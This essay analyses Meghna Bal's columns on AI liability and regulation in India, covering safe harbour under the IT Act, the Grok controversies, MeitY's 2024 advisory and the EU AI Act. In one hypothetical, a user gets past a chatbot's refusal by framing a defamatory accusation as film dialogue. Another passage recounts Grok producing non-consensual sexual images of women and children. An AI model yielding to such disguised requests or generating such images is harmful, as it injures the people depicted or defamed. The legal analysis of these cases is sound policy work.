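# Meghna Bal on AI regulation and liability in India

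## Meghna Bal's work and the Indian law she writes about

Meghna Bal is a lawyer and technology-policy researcher who directs the Esya Centre, a think tank in New Delhi. She writes about how India should regulate generative AI, which includes chatbots and other systems that produce text or images on request. Her central claim is that the makers of these systems have "moderate" control over their output, more than a social network has over its users' posts but less than a newspaper has over its own pages. She made this claim most directly in *Grok* (2025), an opinion piece for the website Basis Point Insight. Indian internet law has categories for social networks and newspapers, but she argues that generative AI fits neither. She therefore wants developers, platforms and users to share the responsibility.

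### Career and affiliations

Bal held a junior fellowship at the Observer Research Foundation, a large Indian think tank, according to her profile at New America, an American think tank. She then set up and led the India office of Consensys, a blockchain company, and worked on legal and policy strategy at the Walt Disney Company. At the Esya Centre she was first a fellow, then also head of research (PYMNTS, *Written By Meghna Bal*), and later director (International Institute of Communications, *Meghna Bal*). These profiles are undated, but the Indian news site ThePrint still listed her as director in December 2025 on its author page, *Posts by Meghna Bal*. ISS New Delhi's *Team* page, which lists her as an advisor, describes her as "a lawyer by training" but names no degree or law school.

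She has also disclosed a tie to Koan Advisory Group at the foot of her articles. In January 2024, the note under *2024 will be the year of AI. Here's what to expect*, part of a series that ThePrint ran jointly with Koan, described her as a consultant to the firm on emerging technology. In April 2025, the note under ThePrint's *AI regulation gets trickier with Grok. India needs adaptive, not reactionary policies* described her as director of Esya and "an advisor to Koan". Her biographical note in Basis Point Insight, published a day earlier, mentions only Esya.

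Koan is a technology-policy consulting firm in New Delhi. One of its partners, Vivan Sharan, advises Fortune 500 companies, international organisations and governments, and sits on the board of the Esya Centre, according to inSIG's *Vivan Sharan*. BW Businessworld's *Vivan Sharan* describes the firm's business as consulting and "policy advocacy". A blog in Koan's name from early 2019 records the firm's responses to government consultations on film and sports-broadcasting law, and its experts' posts for the Motion Pictures Association about an industry conference. Sharan moderated a panel at that conference on which an Esya fellow spoke. So the two organisations have at least a board member and an advisor in common.

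The Esya Centre says its mission is to produce empirical research and "thought leadership" that will lead to new policy ideas. This statement appears in the covering letter to Bal and Batta (2023), *Esya Centre's response to TRAI's CP on Regulating Converged Digital Technologies*, a submission to India's telecoms regulator. Neither the letter nor Sharan's profile identifies the centre's funders, and it is unclear how much of its money, if any, comes from Koan or from technology companies.

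### What she has written on AI

Bal's main writing on AI consists of six opinion pieces. She wrote about access to supercomputers in February 2023, deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio of real people) in September 2023, and the year ahead, including the copyright suits against OpenAI, in January 2024. In March 2024 she wrote about a government advisory on AI models, and in April 2025 she wrote two pieces about Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. Five of the pieces appeared in ThePrint and one in Basis Point Insight, and none is an Esya Centre paper.

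Bal's AI articles are newspaper columns, which have room to say that responsibility should be shared but little room to say in what proportions or who would decide. She has written at greater length with Mohit Chawdhry in *Virtual Digital Assets Regulation in G20 Countries*, an Observer Research Foundation paper that quantitatively compares G20 members' positions on crypto-assets. Her AI articles include no similar comparison.

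The supercomputer piece differs from the others because it concerns industrial policy rather than liability. Its headline calls for taking the machines from the Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's leading public engineering schools, to the private sector. Bal returned to computing power in January 2024, when she described a split among Indian business leaders. Nandan Nilekani favoured small models for particular tasks, arguing that a country short of resources should not chase the largest systems. Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance Industries, wanted India to build its own large models, trained on Indian languages. Bal did not pick a side, and explained that the choice was hard because more parameters, the internal variables a model uses to make predictions, can bring new abilities but need very powerful computers.

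The 2023 submission to the telecoms regulator is Bal's fullest statement of her thinking on licensing. It is not about AI, but her later columns use similar reasoning. The regulator had raised the possibility of bringing "over-the-top" services, which reach users over the open internet, under a framework like the one for telecoms companies. Bal and her co-author Noyanika Batta replied that licensing is justified for telecoms operators because they use radio spectrum, which is scarce and public, and work in a market where high initial costs encourage monopoly. Streaming and messaging apps, they argued, use no spectrum of their own, and a customer can keep several on one phone. They then listed the laws that already applied to such apps, from interception to consumer protection, and warned that a "permission-based regime" could hamper innovation.

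This is a fairly strong argument against copying telecoms licences. It is a weaker argument against permits in general, because governments also license things, such as medicines, for reasons unrelated to scarcity. The 2023 document did not need to address whether AI models are more like apps or more like medicines.

### Publishers and intermediaries

Suppose a man falsely writes that a named pharmacist sells fake medicine. If a newspaper prints his words, it is a publisher. Its editors chose to run the accusation and could have checked it first, so the pharmacist can sue the paper as well as the man.

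Now suppose the man types the same words into a social network. He is still answerable for them, but the network is an intermediary because it stored and displayed what he wrote, possibly without anyone there reading it. Bal's ThePrint article on Grok explains that publishers create their own content and are liable if it is unlawful, while intermediaries carry content that users create, and lawmakers in many countries gave them a "safe harbour", a conditional protection from liability for that content.

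Section 2(1)(w) of the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), India's main internet law, defines an intermediary, with respect to a particular electronic record, as someone who receives, stores or transmits the record on behalf of another person, or who "provides any service with respect to that record". Rajkotwala and Ghopesh, in *Artificial Intelligence under India's IT Rules* (2026), stress that the definition attaches to a function and not to a company. For example, a newspaper that runs a website with a comment section is the publisher of its articles but can still be an intermediary for its readers' comments. They cite the legal scholar Vasudev Devadasan, who says the government has often overlooked this and treated intermediary status as something a whole company either has or lacks.

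Bal writes that safe harbour depended on "an almost complete absence of involvement in the creation of the content". Indian courts have accepted other kinds of involvement. In *Snapdeal v. GoDaddy* the Delhi High Court accepted that a domain-name registrar's services could include brokering names and registering alternatives, and in *Amazon v. Amway* it accepted that a marketplace could store, pack and deliver the goods its sellers listed. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh reconcile these cases with the statute by pointing to the words "that record". On their reading, a service can be active and profitable and remain an intermediary so long as it works on a record that a third party has already made.

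Bal's summary is therefore closer to the case law than it looks. A company can handle other people's material, even very actively, and still be an intermediary, but it may lose that status if it makes the material itself. A network that shows the man's post to thousands of people is still dealing with his record. If its own staff had written the accusation, the network would be in the same position as the newspaper.

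### How a platform gains and loses safe harbour

The safe harbour in Section 79 of the IT Act covers only third-party information. Broadly, an intermediary qualifies if it only provides access to a communication system, or if it does not start the transmission, choose its recipients, or select or modify its contents. In either case, it must also observe "due diligence", which the government sets out in rules.

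An intermediary can lose its protection under section 79 by conspiring in the unlawful act, or by aiding or inducing it. More often, the dispute is over how it responded to an objection. Section 79 also withdraws protection from an intermediary that has "actual knowledge" of unlawful material, or a government notification about it, and fails to remove it promptly. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court held that actual knowledge requires a court order or an official notification, not just a complaint from an aggrieved person. The network therefore does not lose its protection just because the pharmacist complains about the post, but it does if he obtains a court order against the post and the network leaves it up.

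Without safe harbour, the network has to defend the claim like any other defendant, but the pharmacist still has to prove that it defamed him.

The threat of losing immunity affects how platforms behave well before any trial. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh expect platforms to comply with government directions instead of contesting them, because challenging the intermediary regime would put their own immunity at risk. In private suits, claimants trying to remove that immunity have commonly argued that the defendant was never an intermediary. That argument is difficult to make about an ordinary user's post, but much easier when the platform's own software wrote the words.

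Bal singles out Rule 3(1)(b) from the due diligence duties in the IT Rules of 2021. As she describes it, the rule requires intermediaries to make reasonable efforts to ensure that users do not share certain prohibited content, and to tell users about their content policies in the language each user prefers. Because the duty is to make an effort, a network that has clear rules, publicises them and tries to enforce them has not broken it just because one accusation against a pharmacist got through. Never telling users the rules would leave a network in a worse position, whatever any particular post contains.

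These duties grew in 2026, when amendments required intermediaries whose tools can produce "synthetically generated information", the rules' term for content made or altered by AI, to label it, among other obligations. A further proposal, which Rajkotwala and Ghopesh criticise, would make compliance with the advisories, guidelines and codes of practice of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) part of due diligence too. Advisories currently have no binding force of their own. Under the proposal, MeitY could change the conditions of safe harbour by issuing a notice, provided the notice was consistent with the Act and the rules. More change may follow, though slowly. On 8 October 2026 the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised an AI consultation paper within a month, but it was still delayed on 6 December, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced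 AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

### What speech the state may restrict

The Act and the rules are subject to the Constitution. Article 19 guarantees freedom of speech, and Article 19(2) allows the state to impose reasonable restrictions by law on only eight grounds: the sovereignty and integrity of India, the security of the state, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, decency or morality, contempt of court, defamation, and incitement to an offence. Bal treats this list as the limit for any regulation of AI output, and she points to a Supreme Court ruling of March 2025 that speech does not have to be restricted merely because it may offend the majority.

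Defamation is on the list, so a law that lets the pharmacist sue is constitutionally secure, whether the accusation appeared in print or online. But the state could not ban a post for insulting a popular politician if it defamed no one and fell under none of the other seven grounds. This was relevant when Bal was writing because the controversy over Grok in India had begun with its answers to questions about political leaders.

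She adds that a competent court must decide whether a given piece of speech falls within one of the grounds. This is too broad a description of Indian practice. Her own 2023 submission with Batta lists section 69A of the IT Act, which lets the central government direct an intermediary to block public access to information. If officials regard a post as a threat to public order or national security, the government can order it blocked without going to court first, and a court considers the order only if somebody challenges it. Section 69A does not cover defamation, so the pharmacist would still need a judge.

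## Who is liable for what a generative AI system produces

Bal wrote both of her columns on Grok in April 2025, a few weeks after the chatbot became a political issue in India. X users can question Grok publicly by tagging its account under a post. In March, many asked it about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, his Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and the party's ideological parent, the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh. According to *X in India* (Waghre, 2025), Grok listed mostly right-wing accounts when asked which influencers spread fake news, and BJP supporters then asked it to list "anti-Hindu" ones.

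The government sent X no formal notice. Unnamed officials told reporters they were in informal discussions with the company and were concerned about abusive Hindi slang, not what Grok had said about politics. Waghre also cites a Times of India report that people whose questions drew "inflammatory" answers might face criminal action. So within about a week officials had pointed to both the platform and its users, and it was unclear which of them was legally responsible.

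### Moderate control

Bal begins by saying that a chatbot's maker has "moderate" control over its output. The maker can train the system to refuse certain requests, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but Bal notes that users can often get around these refusals with clever prompting.

The user also contributes to the output. Grok's reply depends on the question, and it also seemed to match the user's tone, whether polite or abusive. Treating the company as a publisher would ignore the user's part, and Bal warns that this could lead to "nuisance laws" that hold companies liable for output users deliberately tried to elicit. But treating it as an intermediary would ignore the system's part. She says regulators must decide how far to treat systems like Grok as publishers, with strict content duties, or whether to set up a system of due diligence instead, but she does not say which they should choose.

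In ThePrint, Bal imagines a historian who asks a chatbot for examples of hate speech to use in a book, and another person who uses a chatbot to produce and spread speech that incites violence. The historian has done nothing unlawful. Because the two cases differ in context and intent, Bal thinks rules set in advance (ex-ante rules) will often fail to work as intended, and that review after the event (ex-post review), often by courts, "might be a more suitable approach in many situations".

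This is a good argument about a private chatbot. The historian and the agitator could type the same request and receive the same list, so a filter would have to refuse both or answer both. They differ in what they do with the list afterwards. The argument is less convincing for Grok on X, where the reply appears in public as soon as the system writes it, so the user can't review a draft or decide separately whether to publish it.

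### The same accusation from three chatbots

In another version of the pharmacist example, a user finds a post about his shop, tags Grok and asks whether the shop is any good. Grok replies that he sells fake medicine, which nobody had alleged.

Bal asks, but does not answer, whether Grok is part of X's intermediary service and must therefore refuse queries that conflict with the IT Rules or X's own guidelines. Her account of control suggests that the companies behind Grok bear more responsibility for this reply than X would for an ordinary user's post, and that the user, who asked an innocent question, bears very little. But she does not say how much more responsibility the companies bear, or how to divide it between xAI, which built Grok, and X, which deployed it.

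Rajkotwala and Ghopesh suggest an answer based on the wording of the IT Act. When a user tags Grok under a post, the post already exists, Grok does not alter it, and the reply follows the user's instruction. Grok could therefore count as a service "with respect to that record", which would make X an intermediary for the reply. They add that this argument is weaker if Grok invents something defamatory that was in neither the post nor the instruction. On that view, X would struggle to claim safe harbour against the pharmacist, but would have a better claim if Grok had summarised an accusation made in the original post.

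Bal also asks whether the liability rules would differ if the user had tagged Perplexity's bot, which answers questions on X but belongs to a different company. She assumes the same reply and the same damage to the pharmacist, and again gives no answer. If responsibility depends on control, more of it should fall on Perplexity and less on X, which only displayed a reply written by another firm's system. DSK Legal's *From Neutral Conduits to Content Architects* draws a similar distinction between "facilitative" and "integrative" uses of AI on platforms. Perplexity's bot looks closer to facilitative use, and Grok to integrative use.

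In the third version, the system refuses to accuse a named person of a crime, so the user disguises the request as film dialogue and then posts the resulting accusation. Bal comes closest to settling liability in this version, writing that the situation "may warrant regulatory concession and provision of safe harbour" because developers find such attacks hard to foresee. The accused pharmacist could still sue the user.

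There is some legal support for treating the user as the originator of an AI system's output. Section 11(3) of the IT Act can make the operator of an automatic system the "originator" of its messages, which would count against the developer. But Rajkotwala and Ghopesh point out that the guide to the United Nations model law behind the Act limits this rule to messages produced without direct human involvement. If the user is the originator, the output is third-party information, the only kind that section 79 protects. That reading is easiest to accept when the user has worked hard to get the system to produce the words.

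Bal does not say how good the safeguards have to be. A developer with a weak filter could describe every misuse as an attack, and she found it unclear how far Grok had guardrails. A court would need a standard for adequate safeguards before it could apply her concession, and developers would have to meet that standard before releasing a system. Her after-the-fact approach therefore depends on at least one duty that applies in advance. The due diligence system she mentions could impose that duty, but she does not describe what the system would contain.

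### The Air Canada case

The one decided case Bal discusses is a Canadian one, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death when a chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively. Airline staff later told him that he could not. He brought a small claim, which a member of the Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024.

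Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this (McMillan, *A Word of Caution*). It found that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

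Bal reports the outcome correctly, but the decision does not go as far as her conclusion that "platforms hosting AI tools might be held liable". Air Canada was using a chatbot to tell customers about its own fares, not hosting anyone else's information. The pharmacist's case also differs because he never relied on what Grok said, and his complaint is that other people might believe it. The Air Canada ruling came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and does not bind Indian courts.

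The case also complicates her explanation that Indian law is a "gray area" because the user and the AI both help create the content. Moffatt helped create the answer by asking the question, and the tribunal still held the airline responsible. A user's participation seems to matter much less when he wants a true answer than when he is trying to extract a false one.

Moffatt's case against Air Canada supports Bal's preference for review after the event, because he recovered his money without any regulator having approved the chatbot first. But Bal elsewhere cites customer-care bots on food-delivery apps as an example of benign AI that needs no licence, and Air Canada's chatbot was doing much the same job when it misled him.

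### Review without a court

Bal's view that a court must decide whether speech is unlawful has another exception besides the blocking power in section 69A. Officials also send platforms takedown orders under section 79(3)(b), which removes safe harbour from a platform that ignores an official notification. Many of these orders go through Sahyog, a Home Ministry portal. Waghre notes that this route has even fewer safeguards than section 69A. The railways department used it seven times in about three months, against posts about overcrowded trains and vandalism.

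X challenged the practice in the Karnataka High Court in March 2025. According to the Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok's images*, the court held that a platform could lose its protection if it failed to comply with section 79(3), and the case then went on appeal to a Division Bench. Platforms also have reason to comply because the government can hold their employees in India personally liable, as *Safe Harbor and Content Moderation Regulation* (2025) notes. Musk said in 2023 that he would rather obey Indian law than see staff jailed.

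These orders are a form of ex-post review because they come after publication. Bal contrasts advance rules with courts and leaves out the ministry, which also acts after publication. This omission matters because she wants later review so that someone can weigh context and intent. An official with a takedown portal can act faster than a judge, which helps a victim, but has less reason to consider whether the offending passage came from a historian.

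Verma and Luthra (2026), in *Regulation By Injunction*, argue that Indian judges are already shaping AI policy through injunctions, at a time when people can clone a voice or put a face into a fabricated video.

### What a victim would have to prove

People harmed by an AI system may struggle to prove their case even if they have a right to sue. In *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime*, a February 2026 report from the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, Menon, Deshmukh and Bharuka explain that a claimant traditionally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused real harm. They find that AI makes several of these steps harder. Indian law does not clearly recognise the separate roles of developers, data providers, deployers and users, so a claimant may not know whom to sue. The system's workings are also opaque, and outsiders have difficulty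 getting evidence about them. They write that the result is often "procedural dead-ends and unremedied harms".

Their report deals mainly with product liability under consumer law and leaves out tort, the branch of law that includes civil defamation. The pharmacist would avoid some of these difficulties because the accusation is visible on the screen, but he would face others once a court applied Bal's reasoning. He would need the full conversation to know whether the user tricked the system, and the developer's test results to know whether the safeguards were any good, and he has neither. Claimants need more of the records that defendants hold when liability depends more on context and intent.

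Menon and colleagues propose easing this by giving claimants rights to evidence and letting courts presume causation in some cases. They also recommend dedicated AI benches within existing courts, with technical experts to assist judges. Their central proposal is to match each party's legal responsibility to its control over the system. This is close to Bal's idea of moderate control but goes further towards a workable scheme. Bal's columns do not discuss evidence or the burden of proof. ThePrint's *Who is liable if AI causes you harm?* reports on a 2026 working paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras that questions whether the Consumer Protection Act can assign responsibility for harm from AI products.

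### The sexualised images of January 2026

In a second and much more serious Grok controversy, around the start of 2026, users got Grok to make sexually explicit and degrading images of women and children without consent, and the images spread across X. On 2 January MeitY sent X a notice alleging that it had failed in its due diligence. The ministry demanded a report within 72 hours and warned that X could lose its safe harbour. X admitted deficiencies in its oversight, removed content and suspended accounts. MeitY called the reply "inadequate" and asked what safeguards Grok had against such images, as the Supreme Court Observer recounts. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok.

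Deshpande and Anam (2026), in *Analyzing Regulatory Gaps Revealed by India's Response to the Grok Debacle*, blame the Grok episode on the light-touch approach that Bal broadly favours in her columns. Both work at the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group. They call the episode the predictable result of letting companies deploy powerful systems without enforceable ex-ante duties, and note that X acted only after large numbers of images had circulated. They want mandatory adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, along with built-in safeguards and checks on training data for abusive images.

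Policy Circle's *Grok episode* argues that the law already covered the abuse and that the failure was one of "platform discipline", because X had guardrails but did not apply them seriously. It opposes requiring permission in advance because large foreign firms can absorb the cost and Indian startups cannot. Bal also dislikes permits and makes a similar point about small companies. But Policy Circle says India lacks the litigation capacity to rely, as the United States does, on punishing harm afterwards. It prefers audits, financial penalties, complaint systems that work within hours, and withdrawing safe harbour from repeat offenders.

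Bal's columns came out nine months before these images and support only a partial reply. She objected to uniform rules for every kind of AI, said that later review suits "many situations", not all, and asked for regulation proportionate to the risk. A narrow duty to test an image editor before release would fit these positions, though she does not propose one. Her concession for cases where safeguards are defeated would do little to help X if users simply asked Grok for the images and it made them, because those users would not have defeated any safeguards.

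The episode also shows a limit to her argument from context. Deshpande and Anam say these images are wrong because they lack consent, which depends on context that Grok cannot determine from a photograph. Even for images of adults, the argument for case-by-case review seems weak, because a developer can refuse every request to undress a real person in a photograph and lose very little of value. By contrast, a chatbot that refused every request involving hate speech would be useless to the historian. For images of children, the question of consent does not arise, because children cannot give it. Later review also does less for these victims, since a judgment cannot undo the circulation of an image. An ex-ante rule therefore looks much better here than in the examples Bal chose.

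### Whether a chatbot is an intermediary

No court ruled on Grok's status in the January dispute, because MeitY dealt with X by letter. In July 2026, the opposition MP Manish Tewari asked the government in Parliament whether generative AI tools and chatbots qualify as intermediaries. The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, replied that this depends on "the nature of the service provided" and the functions the system performs, according to Outlook India. He added that the IT Act applies regardless of the underlying technology.

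That answer means X cannot claim safe harbour for Grok merely because X is an intermediary for its users' posts, but it leaves open how Grok itself should be classified.

Rajkotwala and Ghopesh think a stand-alone chatbot fits the definition of an intermediary poorly. A user's prompt may be an electronic record, but its main purpose is to start the system, and nobody asks the chatbot to send it to anyone else. If a prompt were enough, almost any software that takes instructions could count as an intermediary. Kushwaha (2026), in *Algorithmic Masquerade*, similarly objects that generative AI recreates material instead of just hosting it. Bar and Bench's *When AI gets it wrong, who pays?* notes that the government accepts in its AI governance guidelines that safe harbour may not clearly apply when a system generates or modifies content.

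Bal asks how much control the company has, but the statutory definition depends on whether the service deals with a record that someone else made. Control becomes relevant later, under section 79's conditions on selecting and modifying information. A chatbot company could therefore show that it had only moderate control over an answer and still not meet the definition.

A company that does not qualify as an intermediary would lose its immunity, but it would also escape the due diligence duties, which bind only intermediaries. Deshpande and Anam warn of this gap for stand-alone chatbots. The 2026 rules on AI-generated content do not close it, because they too apply only to intermediaries. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh argue that courts could strike down the rules to the extent that they try to treat services outside the Act's definition as intermediaries. They expect private claimants to bring the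 challenge.

The government may change the law first. In July 2026 it was reviewing whether AI companies should have the same protection as social networks, as part of its work on a proposed AI law, Outlook Business reported. Manish Mohta, founder of the technology company Learningspiral.ai, told the magazine that liability should be "proportionate and shared among all involved parties". Bal had taken much the same position fifteen months earlier, though neither says what each party's share should be.

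## Government permission, a new AI law and the European model

For two weeks in March 2024, MeitY asked platforms to get its permission before releasing certain AI models. Bal criticised this in both of her columns on Grok a year later, and the episode shaped much of what she says about how not to regulate AI.

### The March 2024 advisory

The advisory followed a dispute over how Google's chatbot Gemini answered the question "Is Modi a fascist?" Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, said the answer directly violated the rules on intermediary liability and criminal law (Sinha, 2024, *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*). MeitY issued the advisory on 1 March, with a general election due the next month. The ministry had already written to platforms about deepfakes in December 2023.

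MeitY told platforms to seek its "explicit permission" before offering any under-tested or unreliable AI model to users on the "Indian Internet". It also wanted them to label synthetic media and ensure their systems did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the electoral process. It suggested a consent pop-up to warn users that an answer might be wrong. Intermediaries had 15 days to report what they had done, according to *India's foray into regulating AI*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

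Start-ups protested at once. On 4 March Chandrasekhar wrote on X that the advisory applied only to "significant platforms" and not to start-ups. Later that day he wrote that a platform that released an under-tested model to the public risked criminal liability and the loss of safe harbour, and could protect itself from both by first asking the government for permission.

Sinha thought these statements left the advisory's scope and effect unclear. Neither the IT Act nor the IT Rules defines "platform", so companies had to guess which of them were significant. MeitY cited no law that let it demand prior approval, and an advisory can only explain duties that already exist. Sinha also asked what power allowed the ministry to protect a platform that was breaking the law, and why start-ups should go without permission if it was a benefit.

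MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March, "presumably due to industry concerns", according to *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), a note by the law firm AZB & Partners. The new version dropped the permission requirement and the status report but kept the labels on synthetic media and the duties on bias and elections. Platforms could now release an unreliable model without permission, provided they labelled its output as possibly wrong. However, IAPP notes that the threat of prosecution now extended to users as well as platforms.

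### Bal's objections

Bal responded within days in a ThePrint column of 6 March 2024, whose headline described AI governance as "a delicate dance between innovation & oversight". She explained her objections to the permission requirement in her April 2025 columns.

In her ThePrint column, Bal writes that MeitY issued the licensing advisory in 2023, in response to deepfakes. MeitY issued it in March 2024, and her Basis Point Insight column, published a day earlier, had correctly placed it "last year". She seems to have confused it with the December 2023 advisory on deepfakes, which it followed up. The error does not affect her argument, but anyone citing the column for the history would need to correct the date.

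She says the ministry was trying to create "a licensing regime for all AI systems in the country". Taken literally, this is too strong, since the advisory covered only under-tested or unreliable models and was not legally binding. But a platform that depends on safe harbour has good reason to treat a ministry's request as an order, so for that platform the permission requirement works much like a licence. It is worse in one respect, because MeitY published no criteria or appeal procedure, whereas a company applying for an ordinary licence can usually find out what the test is and challenge a refusal.

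Bal's objection to the term "unreliable" helps explain her use of "all". She argues that requiring permission for unreliable models was impractical because the output of generative AI is unpredictable by nature. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, and testing cannot prove that it will never say something false. If "unreliable" means "might be wrong", it describes every chatbot, and the ministry's qualification excluded nothing. Sinha makes the related point that "undertested" and "unreliable" have no definition in Indian law and no accepted meaning in the scientific literature.

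This objection succeeds against the ministry's wording, but not against testing models before release. A regulator could set a maximum error rate for a task, such as reading an X-ray, and refuse models that exceed it. MeitY instead took a simpler course on 15 March and asked platforms to disclose the models' unreliability.

Bal also complains that the requirement would have covered "benign" uses, such as the customer-care bot on a food-delivery app. She has a good case on the 1 March wording, since an app that added a chatbot to handle refunds would apparently have needed the same permission as Google did for Gemini. MeitY may never have meant to go that far. Chandrasekhar had said in a post on X that the advisory applied only to significant platforms, and media reports cited in *Beyond the AI Advisory*, an essay from the Centre for Responsible AI, suggested that the ministry sent the revised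 version to only eight of them, including YouTube, WhatsApp and X. Still, a delivery company's lawyers could hardly have relied on a minister's post when the official text contained no such limit.

Her last objection is that policymakers tend to think about a few prominent companies and forget smaller ones that "may lack the resources for complex compliance". She mentions that the government had received 200 applications from AI start-ups. Chandrasekhar's exemption would have met much of this objection if the ministry had written it into the advisory, but a start-up that supplied its model to a large platform would still have had to wait while the platform asked for permission.

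Exempting small firms has a drawback, because a small company can release a tool for making abusive images as easily as a large one. Bal asks only that rules not "disproportionately burden" small firms, which is a more modest request than an exemption. She does not say what a lighter duty would involve.

### The case for the advisory

The Centre for Responsible AI's April 2024 essay calls the 1 March advisory "timely". Companies were releasing generative AI tools at scale just before a national election, and the essay supports the ministry's aim of containing premature releases, biased algorithms and viral deepfakes. It also welcomes the revised version's requirement that platforms warn users they could be suspended or prosecuted for generating unlawful content. Such warnings are easy to add and might make people hesitate.

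CeRAI's essay nevertheless criticises the revised advisory as unclear about whom it covers, how they should comply and who will enforce it. CeRAI argues that fairness is subjective, so a platform cannot easily show that its model is unbiased without technical guidance, test data or benchmarks from the government. The advisory also required platforms to identify whoever had altered a piece of synthetic media, which may not always be technically possible. These criticisms apply to duties that MeitY kept. Bal's columns barely discuss those duties and concentrate on the permission requirement, which MeitY had already withdrawn.

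Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, a brief from the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, takes the quick withdrawal as a sign of the government's agility. This view has some merit, because MeitY heard the complaints and removed the most disputed requirement in a fortnight, while a badly drafted statute could have stayed in force for years. But the ministry had demanded immediate compliance, and it withdrew the status reports only about a day before they were due, so companies that had started on them wasted that work. Bal and the Centre for Responsible AI conclude instead that the government should consult before it acts. Consultation would probably have brought out the same objections before anyone had to comply.

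### What Bal proposes instead

Bal wants rules that are "model-specific and context-specific" and proportionate to the risk. She warns against "homogenising" the regulation of widely different technologies. She says lawmakers should learn from the existing rules for online content, while recognising that generative AI does not always give the same output for the same input. She also wants them to consult carefully and consider the whole industry.

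These are principles for making rules, and she proposes few specific rules. She does not rank uses by risk, name a regulator, set penalties or say which duties, if any, should apply to every system. She also does not explain how risk should be measured or who should measure it.

Her two criteria can also place obligations on different companies. Suppose a developer licenses one language model to a food-delivery app and to a service that gives medical advice. A model-specific rule would regulate the developer and treat both products alike, while a context-specific rule would mostly regulate the two businesses, with much stricter requirements for the medical one. Bal's example of the harmless customer-care bot suggests that she cares more about the use than the model, but lawmakers would have to specify which criterion takes priority when the two conflict.

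The Centre for Responsible AI's essay is a little more concrete. It calls for classifying AI systems by function and risk of harm, and for an inter-agency body to coordinate the rules across sectors. Until those exist, it suggests, platforms should report their internal test results so independent experts can evaluate them. That would give officials some evidence about a model without giving them a veto over it, and it seems compatible with everything Bal says.

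### Comparison with the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI according to risk. It bans a few practices, such as manipulating people's behaviour or exploiting their vulnerabilities, and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, which include hiring and credit scoring. Chatbots generally have lighter transparency duties, and their users must know they are dealing with a machine. Spam filters and similar tools carry minimal risk and need only follow existing law, according to Bar and Bench's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, which compares the Act with India's approach.

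Bal and the EU agree that regulation should be proportionate. Under the European scheme, the customer-care bot on a food-delivery app would usually need little more than a notice that it is a bot. That is close to the result she wants, and the EU reaches it through a general law written in advance.

The EU requires the developer of a high-risk AI system to assess its risks, document how it works, provide for human oversight and show that it meets the AI Act's requirements before putting it on the market. Bal, by contrast, calls advance rules for AI "very challenging" and often prefers later review, because so much depends on context.

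Her reason applies to speech, but most of the EU's high-risk list covers other uses. If a company sells software that ranks job applicants, everyone knows the context before release, so the company can test whether the software marks women down before it rejects anyone. Later review also works badly here, because an applicant who loses a job to a biased ranking may never find out and so never sue. Her argument is much stronger for a general-purpose chatbot, whose maker cannot know what people will use it for. The EU gives the makers of general-purpose models separate duties, including some disclosure about their training material.

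Requiring developers to assess a product before release also differs from requiring government permission. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, the developer carries out the assessment itself and no official has to approve the product. Someone could therefore accept all of Bal's objections to the March 2024 advisory and still support the European model. Her concern about small firms would remain, since assessments and paperwork cost money even when no official has to approve them.

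Bal does not mention the AI Act in either of her April 2025 columns. In July 2022 she argued in ThePrint against "blindly" copying the EU's Digital Markets Act, but that law concerns competition and the power of large platforms, so the article does not show her view on AI rules.

Other Indian commentators do want to borrow from Europe. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, recommends the AI Act's risk-based design, adjusted for Europe's mistakes, and wants the law to hold the state to the same standard as business. Bal's columns on Grok discuss private companies' systems, not the government's own use of AI. Jain and Tiwari (2026), in *India's AI Reckoning*, published in August 2026 on the website that had run Bal's column, urge the government to abandon its light touch, pass a comprehensive law that protects workers and study the EU's risk tiers. Bar and Bench's *Between Brussels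 and Washington, can India script its own AI destiny?* warns that without clear rules, India could become a testing ground for models that stricter regions would reject. It also warns that too much regulation could stifle Indian innovation, which Bal fears too.

### From voluntary guidelines to a proposed law

India has considered risk-based AI rules before. In 2023 MeitY called the IT Act outdated and proposed replacing it with a Digital India Act, whose blueprint referred to the "regulation of high-risk AI systems". Around the same time, in April 2023, the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The Digital India Act has been in draft ever since, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

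In November 2025 MeitY chose voluntary guidelines instead. They set out seven principles, including "Innovation over Restraint", and rely on existing laws and industry regulators. Law School Policy Review (2026) describes this as a "third way" that governs AI through soft law, meaning guidance that courts cannot enforce. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that on 19 December the government told the upper house of Parliament that India did not need a single AI law at that stage. This was close to what Bal had asked for in April, since there were no permits or uniform statute and the government called its approach risk-based.

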